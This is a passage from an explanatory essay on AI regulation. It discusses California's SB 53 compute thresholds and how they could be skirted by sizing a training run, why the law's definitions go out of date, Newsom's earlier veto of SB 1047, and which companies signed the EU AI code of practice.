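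A developer could do something similar with SB 53. A common estimate of the computing used in training is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters a model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces it trains on. With a trillion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text, the total is 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion pieces, it is 1.02 × 10²⁶, just over. Staying under is harder because the law also counts later fine-tuning, and another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations of that would put the smaller project over the threshold. No company is publicly known to have held back a training run for this reason, and one that has already trained a larger model would gain less from doing so.

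Definitions also become outdated. President Biden's 2023 executive order already used 10²⁶ operations as a reporting threshold. If methods become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of effective scale, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in one year would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, though only the Legislature can adopt them. The review covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it needn't cover "critical safety incident", the definition that didn't cover the Hugging Face attack less than ten months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after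 the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

The third possible cost of exact definitions is lost support. Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. In his veto message, he objected that it focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models". But SB 53, which he signed a year later, also applies only to models above a certain size, and its strictest duties apply only to rich companies. The main difference was that SB 53 required less, so the veto is better evidence that bills lose support over strict duties than over exact definitions.

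The EU code is a closer test, because companies could choose whether to sign it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did. Meta refused, although it had signed the looser Seoul commitments, and complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Legal uncertainty is nearly the opposite problem from too much precision. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but it has to find another way to show that it does. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so detailed rules about catastrophic risk evidently didn't deter it.
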